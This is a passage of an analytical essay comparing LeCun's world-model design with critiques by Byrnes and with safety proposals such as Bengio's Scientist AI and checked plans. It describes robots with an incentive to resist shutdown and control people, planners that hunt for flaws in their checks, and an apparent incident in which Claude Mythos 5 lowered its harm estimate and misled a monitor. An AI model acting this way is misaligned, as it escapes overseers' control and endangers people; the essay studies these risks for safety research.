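| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
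| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

LeCun would probably choose the transformer row, because he expects to keep using deep learning. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which could put him a row or two lower. We can't use the formula to determine who is right.

The formula also uses only one observation, the age of the current paradigm. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given even odds of another big advance by 1985. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. The formula would have given about a 21% chance of a wait that long, so this doesn't refute it, but it does show how wide a range of dates the formula allows. The next big advance also may not be the one required for advanced AI.

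Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be. That is a better argument than the arithmetic. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes what some of them are doing. Besides LeCun's AMI Labs, there is Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised over $1 billion. Its founder, David Silver, wants machines to learn entirely from their own experience. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, which works on world models, raised another $1 billion. Unreasonable Labs has $13.5 million to combine language models with explicit symbolic reasoning, which is closer to what Marcus wants. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

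If language models stall because they lack good world models, investors will have even more reason to fund systems that have them, which weakens the persistence premise. The critics could still be right that all attempts to build such systems will fail, but they would need a reason other than the failings of language models.

### Slow institutions

Another argument that we have time doesn't depend on the limits of AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly than the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal".

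If they are right, a stall in language models or a sudden breakthrough would matter less than it seems. A hospital that needs ten years to reorganise around AI will need most of those years whichever kind of AI it buys. For jobs and economic growth, this argument is more convincing than the persistence premise, because it would still hold if a new design fixed every failing of language models.

Slow adoption would also delay some accidents, but this argument, like Brooks's, offers much less reassurance about misuse or loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues still want serious reform of institutions and a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

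### What a stall would change

A stall would probably delay advanced AI, and it would affect what governments should do in the meantime. Byrnes thinks a pause in training the largest models, like the one the Future of Life Institute proposed, is probably good if bigger language models are the path to advanced AI, and probably counterproductive if they aren't. Researchers who couldn't train larger models would put more effort into finding better algorithms, and those might be what makes the next design work.

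The systems that replace language models might also give us less warning. Language models improved in public over several years, so people had time to discover many of their faults, but a replacement might improve faster. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers now exist. Byrnes thinks that with better algorithms, GPT-4's scale or much less would be plenty.

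LeCun said it is science fiction to think that someone will switch on a machine and it will suddenly be superintelligent, and the evidence supports him for world models trained on video. The head of the world-model company Odyssey told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Improving them will take huge amounts of video of everyday tasks, which is so scarce that start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry. That should make progress slower and easier to watch. The shortage of video wouldn't slow down a system that learned from its own trial and error in simulations.

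The biggest loss might be in safety research. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that language models absorb roughly normal human values from their training text, which developers can then adjust. A system that learned only from its own experience wouldn't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents trained to play a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Byrnes doubts that much of the recent research on the character of language models would apply to some of the other designs.

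Methods that depend on reading a system's reasoning might not carry over either, since a machine that plans inside a learned simulator may never put its plan into words. Other precautions depend much less on the design. Cutting test computers off from the internet would be just as useful for testing a world model. Better security at the companies Claude entered would help against any successor and against human hackers.

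## LeCun's design for machines that plan with a world model

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), published before ChatGPT was released, sets out the best-known plan for replacing language models. It describes a machine that would learn a world model, largely by watching, and then use it to choose its actions. LeCun started from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems are still less reliable after millions of practice runs. He argues that the teenager already knows roughly what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast, so she doesn't have to learn it by crashing.

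### The parts of the machine

O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* that LeCun complained on a podcast about "world model" turning into a buzzword. In LeCun's design, a world model is one of several modules, and a robot arm that has to move a cup of hot tea to a tray would use them all.

The *perception* module turns camera images into an estimate of the current state, such as where the cup and the tray are and whether a hand is in the way. The *actor* proposes a series of movements. The *world model* fills in what the camera can't see and predicts the states those movements would lead to. The *cost* module then scores how bad each predicted state is. LeCun calls this score "discomfort", and the machine's only purpose is to keep it low over the long run.

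The cost module has two parts. Engineers hard-wire the *intrinsic cost*, and nothing the machine learns can change it. LeCun's examples for a robot include pain (too much force or heat), hunger (a low battery), and pleasure in people's company and praise. The *critic* learns to predict how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. A half-empty battery may cause no discomfort now, but it will if the nearest charger is far away. To train the critic, the machine looks up an old state in its memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error:

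(IC(sₜ₊ₖ) − TC(sₜ))²

Here IC is the intrinsic cost, TC is the critic's estimate, and k is how much later the cost arrived.

The *short-term memory* also keeps track of the world. If someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the machine updates only its entries for the bottle and the two rooms. This is close to the persistent, updatable record that Marcus asks for, although LeCun wants the machine to learn what goes in it.

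The last module, the *configurator*, sets up the other modules for the task at hand and breaks a big task into smaller ones. LeCun calls it "the most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to do this.

### Adding up the cost of a plan

To plan, the machine runs a proposed series of actions through the world model and adds up the costs of the predicted states:

F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

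The machine adjusts its planned series of actions until it can't find one with a lower cost, and plans again after every action or two. The intrinsic cost (IC) and the trainable critic (TC) are both weighted sums of simpler costs, and the configurator sets the weights.

Suppose the tea is 40 centimetres from the tray and someone's hand is resting between them. The configurator has set the critic to charge one point for every 10 centimetres still to go. An intrinsic cost for burning people charges 10 points multiplied by the chance of hitting the hand. The robot compares two plans:

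| Plan | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 20 cm to go, 50% chance of hitting the hand: 2 + 5 = 7 | At the tray: 0 | At the tray: 0 | 7 |
| Round the hand | 40 cm to go: 4 | 20 cm to go: 2 | At the tray: 0 | 6 |

The robot goes round. It would have gone straight across if its world model had put the chance of hitting the hand at 30%, because the straight plan's total cost would then have been only 5. It would also have gone straight across if the configurator had halved the weight on burns, because the total would then have been 4.5.

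A guardrail of this kind is therefore a penalty that a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh. LeCun's intrinsic costs are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights. He warns against giving it more control over them than that, because the machine's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, could become hard to control.

Planning like this is slow, so LeCun's design also lets the machine turn its plans into habits. It plans good actions, then trains a policy to produce similar actions directly, much as an experienced driver changes gear. A machine acting out of habit doesn't consult its world model or its costs, so the guardrails affect it only through the plans it learned from. That seems fine for changing gear, but less so when a familiar action has an unexpected result.

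### Why it doesn't predict pixels

One way to build a world model is to train a network to generate the next frames of a video. LeCun thinks this wastes most of the effort on details nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. A driver can ignore the leaves and predict where the other cars will be.

His alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns the present video clip x into a list of numbers sₓ, and a second encoder does the same for the next clip y. A predictor then tries to get from the first list to the second, and its error is

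distance between s_y and Pred(sₓ, z)

The extra input z represents whatever the present doesn't determine about the future. If a car is approaching a fork in the road, one value of z might mean that it turns left and another that it turns right. The encoders can discard details such as leaves while keeping information about the cars.

The encoders could also drop all information about the clips. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right but the model would be useless. Training therefore has to reward the encoders for keeping as much information as they can while still making prediction easy.

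LeCun also wants to stack these models, so that higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. You can predict that she will mix the batter, fry it and flip the crêpe, even though you can't predict the path of her hand for more than a moment.

Leaving out detail has a drawback for safety, because the cost module judges predicted states and no guardrail can respond to something the encoder has dropped. For example, the encoder might drop whether someone looks uncomfortable, which may be much harder to predict than where they are standing.

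### From the paper to robot arms

Meta ran the first good test of the idea on real robots while LeCun was still there. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an encoder trained on a large collection of videos and then frozen. The researchers added a predictor and trained it on about 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. Nobody labelled the tasks or marked which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then tried the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training video.

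Given a picture of the goal, the system searched for movements whose predicted result was closest to that picture. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A system trained to imitate human operators succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials. Predicting abstract representations was also quicker than generating video. The system took 16 seconds to choose each action, while a planner built on a video generator took four minutes and never completed the cup or box task.

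The tests were easier than they sound, though. The researchers supplied two extra pictures of intermediate stages, whereas LeCun's paper describes a machine that breaks up a long task for itself. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. In the comparison with the video generator, both planners looked only one action ahead.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled the method up at Meta in *RoboJEPA*. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 6,700 hours of robot actions from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final result, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and moved one to the right place in 27%. Their measure of prediction error fell smoothly as they used more computing power. In simulation, the models first learned to move the arm, then to move while holding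 something, then to get round an obstacle, and finally to push an object towards a target.

Models that control robots from written instructions are still competitive. One such model, which had extra training on the same type of robot, moved objects to the right place in 53% of trials but never completed the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the two systems received their goals in different forms.

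Planning with V-JEPA 2's world model often fails on harder tasks. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports results on six such tasks, including opening a drawer with a cup in the way. A planner using a retrained version of the model succeeded in 24 of 120 trials. A new method that also learns from practice what the robot can reach succeeded in 64.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris the next month. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, but AMI Labs doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

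It has been secretive about what it is building. Michael Rabbat, who runs its work on world models, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). But LeCun has kept publishing. *LeWAM* (2026), which describes a related design, cites his paper on LeWorldModel, a model that learns directly from pixels. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in late May showed that current models are brittle.

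Nothing described here is close to dangerous. The machine puts a cup in the right place most of the time, and it needs help to do so. But it has a world model in the sense LeCun cares about, and its performance has improved with scale. So the persistence premise gets no support from the design preferred by LeCun, the best-known critic of language models.

### Why LeCun isn't worried

LeCun's main argument is that people could control such machines. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he said that their design would leave them unable to do anything except pursue the goals people had set. Engineers would add guardrails as further objectives, so that the machines looked for the best way to do their task without hurting anybody.

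Nobody can talk the machine out of a rule that is part of its fixed cost function. This is an advantage over a language model, whose rules are more text for it to interpret. But someone could still fool the machine's perception or world model about whether the rule applies.

LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. People and chimpanzees compete for status because they evolved in groups where status was an advantage. A machine has no such history, so it would try to dominate only if somebody designed it to. He expects engineers to develop AI gradually, as they did turbojets.

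LeCun is scornful of people who disagree with him. He told Forlini that effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, is "super toxic", and that it is "incredibly destructive for everybody" when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say AI could kill us all. Neither remark helps settle whether his own machine would be safe.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes is an unusually well-placed critic of LeCun's paper because he also expects advanced AI to be modelled on the brain and agrees with much of the design. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects that LeCun describes the intrinsic cost, which determines what the machine will try to do, in only a few vague phrases. Several of the costs LeCun does mention also look dangerous.

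A robot that dislikes a low battery, its version of hunger, and can predict that people may decide not to recharge it has a reason to make sure they can't stop it. It might start by trying to charm them, but finding a way to recharge without asking would serve it better. Similarly, a robot that dislikes pain has a reason to control anyone who might hurt it, and a curious robot has a reason to control anyone who might leave it with nothing interesting to do.

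This is instrumental convergence, which Byrnes illustrates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". The argument holds even if LeCun is right about dominance, because none of these robots seeks power for its own sake.

LeCun also suggests that a machine could feel good "when influencing the state of the world", to encourage it to act. He probably had in mind something like a baby shaking a rattle. But a machine can't influence the world when it is switched off, so a capable machine with this drive would have a reason to stay switched on, whatever its task.

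Byrnes doubts that the machine would learn much if engineers left out the curiosity cost. Even removing all three costs wouldn't be enough, because a machine with the goal of designing a better solar cell, which is exactly the sort of job people want advanced AI to do, would still have reasons to gather resources and stay switched on.

Another reply is that human employees feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and most of them are pleasant if you treat them well. Byrnes answers that most people also value kindness and friendship for their own sake. A sociopath feels hunger, pain and curiosity too, but treating him well doesn't make him kind. He may act kindly while it benefits him, then betray you when the situation changes.

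### Building in kindness

LeCun proposes some social costs, such as pleasure in people's joy and praise and discomfort at their pain. He doesn't explain how to write them, so Byrnes tries to work out a method. Developers would record what the robot sees and hears while it moves about, then pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, is praising the robot or is in pain. They would train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it into the intrinsic cost.

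The robot would get nearly perfect scores if it strapped people into beds and gave them a constant supply of heroin. In their delirium, they would thank it over and over for keeping the drip running, so it would have company, joy and praise, and nobody would be in pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would. He points out that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, although it would presumably feel wonderful.

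LeCun could fairly say that he never proposed this rating scheme, and Byrnes admits that he is guessing. Designers could easily add a cost for strapping people to beds, but they would have to anticipate that behavior, and then whatever loophole the robot found next. Byrnes challenges LeCun to write down any intrinsic cost that gives us good reason to expect a machine that is both highly capable and either controllable or kind. He thinks this is probably possible, since something in most human brains has this effect, but nobody yet knows what it is.

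### A planner finds the mistakes

Any trained network makes mistakes on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. Usually it encounters those inputs by chance. The problem is worse in LeCun's design because the planner searches for the plan with the lowest cost, which can lead it to cases where the cost module wrongly gives a very low cost.

Byrnes describes two places where this could happen. The first is the frozen network that scores kindness. A robot might discover that it enjoys films of happy people, start making its own, and find that an odd texture makes them extraordinarily pleasing. The texture has nothing to do with happiness, but the network mistakenly scores it highly. The robot might then cause harm to keep someone from turning the film off.

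The second is the critic, which has to judge plans for situations that have never occurred. If a machine can invent new technology, many of its plans will lead to such situations. Suppose the critic is badly wrong about one plan in 1,000 and rates that plan as excellent. A planner that considers 10 plans will encounter such a mistake about 1% of the time. V-JEPA 2's planner tries 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, or 8,000 in all, and a planner that considers that many would almost certainly encounter one (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9997).

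Engineers can already partly address this problem by restricting the planner to familiar actions. V-JEPA 2's planner was limited to moving the arm about 13 centimetres at a time, because bigger movements were rare in the training video and the model's predictions for them were less reliable. A machine restricted in this way will run into fewer of these mistakes, but it will also produce fewer new ideas, which are much of the reason for building advanced AI.

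LeCun's comparison with turbojets is weakest here. Testing a weak engine reveals a lot about a stronger one, because engines don't look for flaws in the test. A guardrail may hold for years against a planner that can't find its flaw, then fail against a better planner. Gradual progress would still help, since engineers would discover many of the simpler mistakes while working with weak machines, but it isn't clear that fixing those would be enough.

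Byrnes thinks the problem should come before the rest of the programme. He writes that if biologists proposed to create a new intelligent species and wrote only a few vague sentences about whether it would care about humans, nobody would accept the excuse that they still had some details to work out. LeCun doesn't appear to have published a reply to the post.

### Leventov's repairs

Roman Leventov, another writer on AI safety, did answer Byrnes. His *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much of each plan comes from social costs and how much from things like power and resources. Saving energy should dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, but making people happy should usually matter more when it plans its day. If a plan for the day were mostly about charging the battery, the controller would interrupt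 and make the machine plan again.

To deal with mistakes in the critic, he would train extra critics to check whether a plan met human standards in ethics, science, psychology and several other subjects. He thinks the machine can't reliably make people happy unless it defines and recognises happiness as they do.

Leventov acknowledges that the controller might fail, or that the robot might tamper with it. He points out that a robot able to do that could also tamper with the intrinsic cost, which is "immutable" only in the sense that training doesn't change it. He isn't sure that a network could learn a subject like ethics in this way, and people don't agree about ethics.

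Byrnes set that last problem aside by supposing that only one person's opinion matters and that she is certain what good philosophy and good physics look like. Even then, he had no idea what code to write. His doubt seems fair, since the extra critics would also be trained networks, and a planner could search for their mistakes just as it searches for the first critic's. The controller is a better idea because it checks for a specific warning sign, but a robot that really did classify the people on heroin as happy would pass that check.

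Leventov next suggested training the machine on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model. LeCun's machine would then learn how to behave from the kind of system he wants to replace.

### Would it be harder to align than a language model?

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) predicts that superintelligence will come from a design more like a brain than a language model, and that this design will be far harder to align and much more prone to scheming and deception.

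His reason, which he develops in a second post, is that a language model's predictions about people turn directly into behaviour. If people in its training text usually refuse to poison their neighbours, the model will tend to write refusals too. LeCun's planner could watch a million hours of people helping each other and become very good at predicting when they will do it, but whether it helped anyone itself would still depend on its costs.

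This is probably the strongest reason to think that fixing language models' lack of a good world model could make AI more dangerous. The contrast has become less sharp because developers now train language models heavily by trial and error, which rewards results whether or not a person would have acted that way. Byrnes notes that people who expect language models to become superintelligent may fear later models for the same reasons he fears their replacement.

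He also expects much less warning than LeCun does. He argues that the human brain shows a fairly simple learning method can master nearly everything, and that once researchers find something like it, they might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Training it might take a single gaming graphics card. He guesses this is 5 to 25 years away.

The evidence so far seems to fit LeCun's view better. Meta's robot models improved steadily over a large range of computing power, and Zholus and colleagues could predict the biggest models' performance from the smaller ones. Skills appeared more abruptly, and none of the models could push an object to a target until training had used around 10²² calculations. Byrnes would answer that these models don't use the method he has in mind. That may be true, but then his estimate rests mostly on his own views about how the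 brain works.

Byrnes also complains that researchers trying to replace language models often describe their work with words like "controllability", which lets them present it as a safety measure. LeCun's remark about goals fits this pattern. Byrnes thinks such researchers are generally sincere but mistaken.

### Knowing what people want

Some critics think this discussion makes the machines implausibly stupid. Melanie Mitchell, who argued on LeCun's side in Toronto, has objected to stories such as one in which a superintelligent machine is told to fix the climate and gets rid of people to do it. Her objection is that a machine clever enough to do that would surely know that nobody wanted it to.

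Mitchell is probably right that the machine would know, since current chatbots can already explain why this would be a terrible way to fix the climate. Her answer would be a good one if the worry were that a very capable machine would misunderstand a simple request.

The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. LeCun's design puts the two in separate parts, with the machine's knowledge of people in its world model and its aims in its costs. The robot with the hot tea in the earlier example might correctly predict that the person will be furious if it slides the cup straight across. Unless some cost depends on people being furious, that prediction adds nothing to the total cost. A better world model would make the prediction more precise but wouldn't change what the robot does.

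Language models aren't divided so cleanly, but the Claude incidents showed a similar gap between what a model could say when asked and what it did.

Mitchell's point could still be useful to LeCun. If the world model learns what people want, engineers might write a cost that refers to that knowledge, so the machine would try to do what people mean. They would first have to find that knowledge among the numbers the encoder produces. Those numbers may also change meaning as the machine learns, while the intrinsic cost that uses them stays fixed. And the planner would look for situations in which the numbers wrongly indicated that people were satisfied.

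Mitchell has also questioned whether intelligence can be separated from goals. People's aims change along with what they know, and perhaps no machine could become generally intelligent while keeping one goal fixed whatever it learned. That would make the single-minded paperclip machine impossible. It would also weaken LeCun's case for safety, which depends on an intrinsic cost that learning never changes. If Mitchell is right, LeCun's machine will either fall short of general intelligence or not keep the goals its engineers gave it.

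## World models as a safety tool: Scientist AI and checked plans

LeCun and Byrnes disagree about whether anyone knows how to give safe goals to a machine with a world model. Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid the problem by giving the machine no goals. Like LeCun, he wants AI to have an explicit world model, but he would use it to answer questions and to check other AI systems' planned actions.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called *Scientist AI*. They argue that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning ways of affecting the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible, but it would have no goals and could only give probabilities.

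### Averaging over theories

The design has two parts. The first is a world model that proposes theories to explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects. Each theory T gets a weight that depends on how short it is and how well it fits the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(D | T)

The second part, the *inference machine*, is a neural network that answers questions. It doesn't pick the best theory. It averages the answers of all the plausible ones, so the chance that an action a will do harm is

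P(harm | a) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | T, a)

Suppose an agent in a hacking test wants to publish some software, and a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of doing harm. Two theories fit the evidence. The internet is probably simulated (95%), in which case publishing harms nobody. But it may be real (5%), in which case publishing does harm nine times out of ten. The chance of harm is

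0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

That is 4.5%, so the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the likelier theory would have estimated the chance at zero.

Claude Mythos 5 reasoned in roughly that way, and it lowered its 5% estimate to 1% or 2% when researchers questioned it. At 1%, the chance of harm in this example drops to 0.9%, and the guardrail allows the action. The guardrail therefore protects people only if the estimate comes from a source with no stake in finishing the task.

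Scientist AI is also meant to distinguish what someone wrote from what is true. If its data includes the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it should conclude that somebody wrote this, perhaps because they believed it, and assess separately whether it is true. Anthropic's monitor needed this ability when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

Limiting the risk of each action is not enough for a long job, though. If an agent takes 1,000 actions that each have an independent 0.9% chance of doing harm, it will almost certainly do harm at least once (1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9999). Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to keep no memory between questions, because lasting memory could help it develop goals. So the software around it would have to track the total risk across actions.

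### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

LawZero has mainly published theory so far. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them, so that the system can think creatively without the generator judging its own work. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that the central predictor should never have to act as an assistant. Training a model to please people teaches it to choose answers for their effects, and LawZero thinks this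 can lead to unintended goals.

In July, LawZero announced a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). To do serious damage, a predictor would have to understate the danger across many questions in a coordinated way, and its training would not reward this. If very few of the networks that training could start from are inclined to do it, and other assumptions about how training proceeds hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. This is a more careful argument than most AI developers offer, but nobody has yet used the training method at the scale of the leading models.

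LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will first monitor other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that look too risky. Bengio and colleagues expected early guardrails to be existing language models with extra training, followed by a Scientist AI trained from scratch. As of 2025, researchers had tested the methods for weighing theories only on specialised problems with short theories.

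LawZero's hardest task may be catching up with the leading AI companies. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI could find a way around it. LawZero therefore has to build a system that understands the world as well as the leading companies' AI does, with much less money than even AMI Labs has raised.

### Plans that come with a proof

A guardrail that estimates probabilities can still get them wrong. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) wanted safety guarantees closer to those engineers provide for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of bridges. AI companies mostly rely on tests. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around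 its safety rules within a day of its release.

The proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a *specification* that states mathematically which results are acceptable, and a *verifier* that uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification. Bengio is one of the 17 authors, along with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a rulebook that ranks avoiding a collision above staying in lane. The world model would cover the roads, the weather, and how drivers and pedestrians behave. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, say in a blizzard the model didn't cover, a simpler backup system would take over and follow a shorter list of rules.

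A plan either meets the specification or it doesn't, whereas in LeCun's design a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh a built-in cost. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that it be possible to satisfy the specification completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep optimizing after that.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Near the bottom of the scale | Near the top |
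|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | People's intuitions about what looks safe | Everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | A few improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier has probably advanced most since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI to write formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of ordinary code can check a proof that was extremely hard to find. AI systems can now help find very hard proofs. But a proof about a self-driving car is only as good as its model of how pedestrians behave, a limitation that doesn't apply to theorems in pure mathematics.

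Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Even with a perfect proof, the guarantee for a 1,000-step plan is only 37% if the error rate is one in 1,000 per step, and 90% if it is one in 10,000.

The world may be too complicated for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI capable of taking over would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, then so is an accurate world model. The theorem about general agents supports this argument, but it doesn't show that people could read the model or that a verifier could use it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be no model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable.

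Their way around this is to list everything people might do and prove that the plan is safe in every case. That works for a car, which can slow down in case any pedestrian steps into the road. It would work badly for an agent negotiating a business deal, because people can respond to an offer in so many ways that hardly any plan would pass.

### Do the checks work?

The best evidence that a learned world model can make an agent more careful comes from a simulated online shop. In the December 2025 study, Li and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of actions, and also used one of these models to check purchases. Buying something ended the task, so the agent couldn't undo a mistake. Before buying, the agent used the world model to predict the outcome, and it completed the purchase only if the model predicted success.

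With up to two checks per task, all seven agents did better. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, GPT-5's rose from 51% to 53%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by one percentage point. More checks didn't always help. With up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate fell to 26%, probably because the extra checking changed how it behaved afterwards.

"Safer" here means buying the wrong product less often, which is far from preventing a catastrophe, and the agents weren't trying to evade the check. The world models were also least reliable when an agent behaved unusually. In the simulated science laboratory, GPT-4o-mini often made different choices from the stronger agent that had supplied the training data. The action sequences it chose inside the world model succeeded in the laboratory only 49% as often as those it chose in the laboratory itself. Training the world model on several agents'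 behaviour raised the figure to 81%. A guardrail faces a worse version of this problem, because the actions it most needs to predict are ones that well-behaved agents never take.

In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in two language models trained to predict what a computer will do, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. Both are simulators that nobody can inspect, near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. They had another AI write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty, and ran them on a real machine. They then compared what each script printed and its *exit code*, a number that shows whether it succeeded, with each model's predictions.

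| Share of correct predictions | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | 48% | 23% |
| Exit code, all scripts | 91% | 77% |
| Exit code, scripts that finished normally | 97% | 88% |
| Exit code, scripts that ran out of time or memory | 49% | 1% |

The paper reports failure rates of up to 95%, which is how often Qwen-AgentWorld got the exact output wrong in its worst category, where the result depended on things outside the script, such as the state of the network. Nobody could predict some of those results from the script alone. The scripts were also meant to be hard, so the rate doesn't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. And a wrong prediction about a line of text doesn't always matter for safety.

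The last two rows are more worrying. Both models were much better at predicting success than failure, and a check with that bias tends to err by approving bad plans, which is the more dangerous mistake. In one example, a script was supposed to delete old files. The model's prediction relied on the computer having a setting that told the script where to find them. On a computer without that setting, the script would delete system files instead.

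Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted 91% of outputs for scripts with misleading names or structure, and 96% for scripts containing instructions planted to distract it. Both often cause language models to make mistakes. So training a model to predict rather than chat may make it harder to fool in some ways, as LawZero hopes. Imgrund and colleagues knew of no public agent system that relied on such models yet. They recommend giving the model facts about the real machine, running each prediction several times, and limiting what the agent can do even after an action passes the check.

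### Why accuracy isn't enough

Better models would make fewer of these mistakes, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, conclude from a survey of 163 works that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. They imagine a robot that loses track of an obstacle that has gone out of sight. The world model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and by the time the obstacle reappears the robot can't stop. The model could make this mistake even if it were right about nearly everything else in the room.

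A model can also be sufficient for its task but omit information needed for safety. For example, a system that predicts only how quickly a parcel will arrive may represent two situations identically, even though a child is standing behind the van in one of them. Errors in the taxi networks' maps similarly went unnoticed until someone forced a detour.

An agent can find a check's mistakes, much as LeCun's planner can find mistakes in its critic. If a check wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100, an agent that tries up to 100 different harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting one approved (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A guardrail should therefore count rejected plans and alert a person after the first few.

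Wang and colleagues add that a check is good evidence only if it is independent enough of the system being checked. This rules out the simplest arrangement, in which the same world model is used both to make plans and to approve them. The planner will already have chosen a plan that the model predicts is harmless, so checking it with the same model adds almost no evidence. Two models trained on the same data may also share many mistakes.

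Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could also help during an agent's training by pointing out dangerous behaviour and proposing changes, which could produce a better agent. But if the training rewards an agent for passing Scientist AI's check, it will also reward any trick that gets dangerous behaviour past the check, and the developers will no longer have an independent test of the agent's safety.

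### From predicting to acting

A predictor with no goals can still become part of something that has them. All it takes is a short program that asks which action is most likely to achieve a goal g, given the history so far (hₜ), then carries out that action and asks again:

aₜ = the action a with the highest P(g | hₜ, a)

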